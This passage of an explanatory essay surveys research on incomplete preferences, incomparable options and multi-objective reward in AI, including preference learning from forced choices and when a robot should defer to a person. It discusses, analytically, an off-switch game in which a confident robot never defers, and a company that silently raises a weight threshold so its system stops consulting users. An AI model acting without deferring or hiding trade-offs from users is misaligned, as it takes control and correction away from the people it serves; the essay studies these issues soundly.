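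Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, add an opponent with the opposite preferences. They sort outcomes into layers, much as NSGA-II does, with the maximal outcomes at rank 0, the next layer at rank 1, and so on. With a minimum weight of 0.2, plans a, b and d would have rank 0, and c, e and f rank 1. The planner then finds the lowest rank it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In a simulation with two drones, one tries to deliver three packages and the other tries to stop it. From some starting cells, the delivery drone can't guarantee any delivery because its opponent can reach every package first. Where the opponent can't block all the pickups, the delivery drone can guarantee a rank of 0.

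The rank turns an incomplete ordering into a complete one without weights, but it adds judgements that nobody made. For example, it puts b above c, which the city's ordering leaves unranked. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the rank does not capture everything in the ordering, and use it only to find a strategy that no other strategy dominates. The extra rankings do no harm for that purpose, as long as nobody later cites them as evidence that b is better than c.

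### Are there systems based on capabilities?

No published AI system appears to choose from a Pareto front whose dimensions are human capabilities. The closest work is models and proposals. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) describes a simulation of homelessness policy as a Markov decision process. The actions available to a simulated person represent capabilities, blocked actions represent deprivation, and the actions taken represent functionings. How to define the rewards, the hardest part of the evaluation, is still an open research question.

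*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives a formal account of how an AI system can benefit or fail someone. In this account, people evaluate functionings by a vector of values, so they may leave some lives unranked. The paper also sets thresholds for basic entitlements and distinguishes people who choose to live below a threshold from people who have no alternative. Fayard and colleagues suggest grouping citizens who have similar capabilities so that a government can design policies for each group. They illustrate their method with a small example.

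Capabilities fit poorly into these systems because a reward normally depends on what happens, while a capability also includes what a person could have done instead. A reward for nourishment would be the same for a person fasting for religious reasons and one who cannot afford food. To tell them apart, a system would have to estimate the whole set of lives open to each person under every policy it considers.

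### Is one reward enough?

Some researchers doubt that intelligent systems need several rewards. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for instance, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels.

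Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They pointed out that animals have several drives, and that a system that learns about each of its objectives separately can adapt quickly when the priorities among them change. They also warned that a powerful system that maximizes only one number could be dangerous.

The two papers are partly about different things, since a single reward might be enough to produce a very skilful driver but not to express what passengers and pedestrians want. Later mathematical work has concentrated on what a reward can express, and the minibus example shows the main difficulty. Suppose the town ranks the four policies in the table by the lower of each policy's two expected scores. The two mixed policies then score 3 and 2.5, and the two that repeat the same run score 1.5 and 1.

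Assigning a single reward to each run cannot reproduce this ranking. Let the morning runs earn m₁ for the clinic and m₂ for commuters, and let the dry-afternoon runs add n₁ and n₂, respectively, to the expected total. The mixed policies earn m₁ + n₂ and m₂ + n₁, while the others earn m₁ + n₁ and m₂ + n₂. Each pair sums to m₁ + m₂ + n₁ + n₂, so the two mixed policies cannot both beat the other two.

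David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, and gave an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later showed that a single reward can express a ranking based on several objectives only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them.

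These results assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state also recorded the morning run, the afternoon reward could depend on it, and a single reward could rank the mixed policies first. Bob's automaton adds the same kind of memory. So in many cases the limitation comes from what the state records rather than from using a single number.

Memory does not help with unranked pairs. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for one reward to represent them. One condition is completeness. A single reward has to rank *pair* against *tulips* or score them equally, and Bob has neither ranked them nor called them a tie. With two scores per outcome, dominance can reproduce his ordering exactly, for example if *best* gets (3, 3), *pair* (2, 1), *tulips* (1, 2) and *worst*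 (0, 0). Rahmani and colleagues rely on a theorem by the economist Efe Ok that such a list of scores exists for any incomplete ordering of finitely many outcomes.

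## Learning from people who cannot rank the options

Bob told his robot which outcomes he could rank and which he could not. Most AI systems receive less information. To train a language model, developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* describes the common method, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score and that the larger the gap between two scores, the more often people pick the higher-scoring answer.

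A pairwise comparison records that one answer beat the other even when the person cannot rank them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that each entry contains a choice but not the reason for it. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports that people are often indecisive, especially about moral questions, and for several reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, re-examined interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult. One of them told the interviewer, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

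### How a consistent person comes to look careless

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what a learner can infer when people are made to choose between options they cannot rank. Suppose a resident judges plans by health and mobility but has no settled exchange rate between them. If an interviewer makes her choose, she uses whatever weighting comes to mind. One day she gives more weight to health and picks plan a (8, 5, 5) over plan d (5, 5, 8), and the next day she gives more weight to mobility and picks d.

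In their model, the person has two utilities and draws the weight on the first at random each time. The weight averages t, and a larger number s means that it varies less. Let Δ₁ be the lead of option x over option y on the first utility, and Δ₂ its lead on the second. If s is large, she picks x with a probability of about

Φ( (t × Δ₁ + (1 − t) × Δ₂) / (τ × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

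Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The numerator is x's lead at her average weighting. The denominator measures how much that lead changes as her weighting varies, so it is large when x is well ahead on one utility and well behind on the other.

With t at 0.5 and s at 25, the resident picks a over d half the time. If the city adds half a point of health to plan a, she picks the improved plan, a+, over d only 65% of the time, but she always picks it over a. She never picks a dominated plan, and she would have left a and d unranked if the interviewer had let her. A learner that assumes a single score will nevertheless classify many of her choices as mistakes.

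### When a robot should let a person decide

This matters because a robot has less reason to consult someone who seems unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues study this with a game based on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot can carry out a new option, keep the status quo, or defer to a person, who either allows the new option or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, which it has to learn from her past choices.

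Suppose the new option is equally likely to be two points better than the status quo or one point worse. If the robot acts at once, it gains half a point on average. If it defers to someone who always recognises the better option, it gains one point on average, because she stops the bad option and allows the good one. If she errs a fifth of the time, deferring gains 0.7. If she errs more than a third of the time, the robot does better on average by acting alone. If the robot already knows that the option is two points better, deferring to someone who sometimes errs can only reduce its average gain.

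Their Proposition 1 states the general result:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **She never errs** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **She sometimes errs** | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

Forcing a consistent person to choose between options she cannot compare makes her look inconsistent. A robot that is certain of its estimates will then never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start", but their proof does not support a claim that strong. An uncertain robot may still defer to her, though forced choices make consulting her look less useful than it is.

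A simulation of 1,000 cases tested how much it matters to track uncertainty. In each case, the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. When it used only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, it never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty led to similar decisions. Every simulated person had a single utility, though, so these cases do not test what happens when people face incomparable options.

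Proposition 5 covers people who have several utilities and may leave options unranked. The robot compares lists of scores by dominance, and the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. If she makes no errors, deferring to her is never dominated, whether or not the robot is certain.

Benavoli and colleagues add that this result is restricted to cases where one option dominates the other. Without dominance, deferring to the person can be worse than acting at once. Suppose the new option gains three points on one dimension and loses one on the other, and the robot thinks each dimension is equally likely to be the one that gains. In either case, the person could not rank the new option against the status quo, so she would keep the status quo. But the new option's expected gain is one point on each dimension, so acting at once dominates deferring. This example has the same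 structure as Hare's puzzle of the sealed envelopes.

The model also assumes that an undecided person follows Bewley's inertia rule, keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better. A robot that consults her about an unranked pair therefore never changes anything.

### Letting people answer that they cannot choose

An obvious remedy is to let people answer that they cannot rank two options. In one example, Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utilities who kept both options when neither was better on both utilities. From 100 such choices, their method recovered both utilities, up to changes of scale that leave the order the same. *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends learning from comparisons to experts who find some options incomparable.

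Flanigan and Si distinguish two reasons for being undecided. Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. If every dimension counts equally, health gives plan a three points over plan d, and mobility gives d three points over a. Someone who cares about both is *conflicted*. If two plans differ by only a tenth of a point each way, the same person has little evidence for either and is *indifferent*. The model defines her as indifferent if the total evidence is below some threshold, and as conflicted if the total is large enough but the difference between the two sides is less than a set fraction of that total.

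The rule for conflict is another form of Sen's intersection approach. If the fraction is 25%, she prefers an option only when the evidence for it is at least 5/3 times the evidence against it. This is the same as requiring the option to stay level or ahead whatever factor between 1 and 5/3 we apply to each of her usual weights. Plan a only just passes this test against b, with five points in its favour and three against.

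A learner can sometimes infer more from an undecided answer than from a choice. If the resident picks a over d, the learner can infer only that she gives health more weight than mobility, but if she cannot choose, the two weights must be close together.

Flanigan and Si tested this in simulations where a learner had to recover the weights on five features. With both of the model's thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used undecided answers got its total error below 0.05, out of a possible 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a learner that relied on forced choices and 0.34 for one that discarded undecided answers. The forced-choice learner did worse even though the simulated people answered exactly as it assumed. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent improved accuracy very little.

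Forced choices do more damage when undecided people fall back on a habit. Flanigan and Si simulated people who, when undecided, tossed a coin, followed their most important feature, or favoured candidates who resembled themselves. The rule learned from their choices lost at most 2.6% of what was at stake on average, but between 17% and 39% in its worst single decision, depending on the habit.

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, whereas real people might say they are undecided to save effort. The learner was also designed to find one underlying weighting, and finding it quickly does not mean a system will respect the pairs a person leaves unranked.

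A third answer also does not help if the question is too narrow. Flanigan and Si describe someone distributing two goods between two people, one of them a relative. She mainly wants each person to get one, but slightly favours her relative. When she is asked who should get the first good, she cannot apply her concern for equality without knowing who gets the second. The two possibilities cancel out, and her answer shows only that she favours her relative. The same happens with the second good, so a learner concludes that she wants the relative to have both.

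They prove that no number of such questions can reveal a concern of this kind. Comparing complete distributions would reveal it. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities, then using comparisons to find out how much each priority counts.

### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that a system built to optimise cannot recognise incomparability, even if its designers know exactly what people value. A weighted sum ranks every pair of options, while a Pareto front can leave even easy choices undecided. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on a front if enjoying cake were one of the objectives. Measuring how unsure a model is about its next action does not identify incomparability either, since evenly spread probabilities could also come from a tie or missing information.

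Wang thinks this causes three problems. The first, *blockage*, is that many ways of aligning an AI system require exact weights, but for most sets of values no exact weights are correct. Experts could all be certain that a choice between efficiency and fairness is hard, while the system treats it as settled. This is the old objection to a single welfare score, and it is stronger when the system acts on the score without anyone checking.

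*Untrustworthiness* is the worry that we would be suspicious of an agent that never found a choice hard. Wang takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. We would think something was wrong with the student if he found the choice easy. This worry seems the weakest of the three. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without requiring it to recognise hard choices, and a system that labelled a choice as hard would not be safer for doing so.

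The third problem is the *unreliability* of the data. If someone picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona, they may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then talked themselves into a preference. The choice looks the same in all three cases. Wang doubts that a third answer would solve this, because few people can tell incomparability apart from indifference or uncertainty. Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that people may not need to make this distinction if the aim is only to learn weights. It matters later, when someone has to decide whether to toss a coin, look for more facts or discuss the choice further.

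### Reward models that must all agree

Wang's remedy is a system with several reward models, each of which weights the objectives slightly differently. If every model scores the same option highest, the system prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the system treats the choice as hard. A slight improvement to one option usually leaves the rankings in conflict, so the system passes the small-improvement test. Wang offers this as a conceptual sketch and has not built it.

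For weighted sums, this is the test of admissible weights the city has already used. Three models, one at each corner of the range, rank the same pairs as the test with a minimum weight of 0.2, and adding more models within the range changes nothing. Leaving out a corner can change which pairs are ranked. For example, models with the weightings (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) both put a above d, so a system with only those two would not show that choosing between a and d is the hardest choice the city faces.

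The proposal does add some flexibility, since the models can do more than add up weighted scores. They could multiply the scores or give extra weight to health when it is low. Wang also distinguishes the system from *robust optimisation*, which guards against uncertainty about the right weights, because in Wang's system there are no right weights. But the calculation can be identical, and the models might disagree because each had too little training data. Their disagreement is evidence of incomparability only if somebody has already judged every weighting acceptable. The system can only apply that judgement to new options.

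The system also reports too many hard choices. If the models' weightings are varied enough, two plans tie only when they have the same score on every dimension. The system would therefore report a hard choice between two versions of a plan if one were a hundredth of a point better on one dimension and a hundredth worse on another. Flanigan and Si's threshold for indifference would remove such cases, though ignoring small differences can make a ranking intransitive.

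### Resolving a hard choice

Wang argues that even if the system correctly reports that a and d are incomparable, it could not *resolve* the choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Tossing a coin does not count as resolving it. If Sartre's student decides to fight, he changes what he cares about and so becomes a somewhat different person. According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI system revise its objectives in this way. Some systems modify their own rewards, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

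Wang assumes this without trying to prove it, and the distinction is not very clear, since people also deliberate with habits and standards they did not choose. More importantly, it is doubtful that the city should want a system that could settle a hard choice by changing its objectives. As Wang acknowledges, it might also change them in ways that nobody wanted. The main argument for such a system is that picking at random weakens the link between an agent and its actions. That matters if we want to hold AI systems accountable, but for now the city can hold its council accountable instead.

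An AI system could still help people resolve the choice themselves. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, starts from Chang's view that commitment can create reasons. He argues that AI can assist with this process of commitment but cannot discover which option is rational if a person's values do not already determine it. A conversation with a language model may prompt someone to realise what they want, much as talking to a friend might.

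Such help carries a risk that Villiger discusses in connection with film recommendations. A system that predicts what people like can become more accurate by changing their tastes to fit its predictions. The committee should be wary of this if it uses one system to present a and d, record the committee's reaction and predict its choice.

Another response is to stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) summarises a 2024 proposal by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their particular role, which the people affected could agree on even if their preferences differ. For instance, an AI system in a hospital would follow the standards of the medical professions.

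Wang replies that such norms produce hard choices too. Li lists autonomy and beneficence among the principles that doctors and nurses share, and these conflict whenever a patient refuses a useful treatment. Clifford and colleagues similarly argue that a flat list of principles, extracted by researchers from people's choices, is not enough to determine a decision. Wang also worries that relying on experts to state the norms is less democratic than using data from the public. Norms therefore do not remove incomparability, but they can still reduce it. A role can rule out some options and weightings, as when a transport department is not allowed to trade safety for punctuality, and that may be enough to settle many cases.

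### Do language models leave anything unranked?

Language models readily generate statements that a choice is hard, but these may only repeat what people usually say about similar choices. Wang reports that studies of how rationally these models choose assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so these studies could not detect options that it cannot rank. Studies of moral dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which occur between any two options on a Pareto front. Wang concludes that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incomparable, and that choices alone could not show this.

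Wang also doubts that a language model makes choices at all, since it predicts text and plays the part of someone deciding. This doubt is less convincing when the model works as an agent. If it books the flight to Lisbon, it has determined where its user will go, whether or not its internal process counts as choosing.

Forced choices can reveal slightly more than Wang allows. A single score with the same amount of noise in every comparison cannot produce the resident's answers about a, a+ and d. The scores for a and d would have to be equal and the score for a+ much higher, so the resident would choose a+ over d nearly every time instead of 65% of the time. Researchers could run the same test on a language model by sampling many answers to each question and varying the order of the options.

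But answering as the resident did would not prove that the model's ranking is incomplete. A single score would also fit those answers if the noise were greater for options that differ more, as it is in the random-weight formula. Adding a third possible answer would give more direct evidence, but researchers would have to check that the model used it consistently on unfamiliar examples.

Studies of how consistent models' values are do not settle the question. Li cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues in which surveys of models' cultural values failed tests of stability. In a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues, models showed a coherent, humanlike set of values only when the prompt gave them a personality. An answer that changes with the wording is not a sign that the model finds the options incomparable, since it may have no stable ranking at all. People are not very consistent either. In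 experiments by Cettolin and Riedl that Li describes, about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of preference.

### How often would a system have to ask?

If a system cannot rank two options, it can always hand the choice to a person. Whether that is practical depends on how often it happens. Suppose a system compares pairs of options on three independent, normally distributed dimensions, and asks whenever the admissible weights disagree:

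| Lowest weight allowed | Share of pairs it would ask about |
|---|---|
| 0 (dominance only) | 75% |
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 12% |

These figures overstate the number of questions when there are many options, because a third option is often better than both members of an unranked pair. The city's system would need to ask only once, about the plans that remain at the end, which might take a few hours of the committee's time.

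Benavoli and colleagues show how a penalty for asking changes the robot's decision. In the earlier example, deferring to a person who never errs gained half a point more than acting at once, so the robot should ask only if the penalty is less than half a point. A robot that is certain of the person's utility will never ask, however small the penalty. They advise people who want to stay in control not to penalise a system for consulting them.

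Asking a person to choose is less practical in driving. If a car chooses a path ten times a second, it makes 36,000 choices an hour, and asking the driver about 12% of them would mean more than 4,000 questions an hour. Wang points out that handing these choices to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous.

People can set the weights beforehand, as with lung allocation, even if the car must act too quickly to ask them at the time. A public panel could decide how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, and choose a default, such as slowing down, for cases its answers do not settle. This works less well for situations nobody foresaw, so the car would need to record them for the panel to consider later.

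The table also shows a less honest way to reduce the number of questions. A company whose customers complain about interruptions could raise the lowest allowed weight from 0.2 to 0.3, which would cut the number of questions by almost three-quarters. The system would seem more capable, but it would have learned nothing about what its users want. It would have stopped asking about trade-offs on which they might have disagreed with it.
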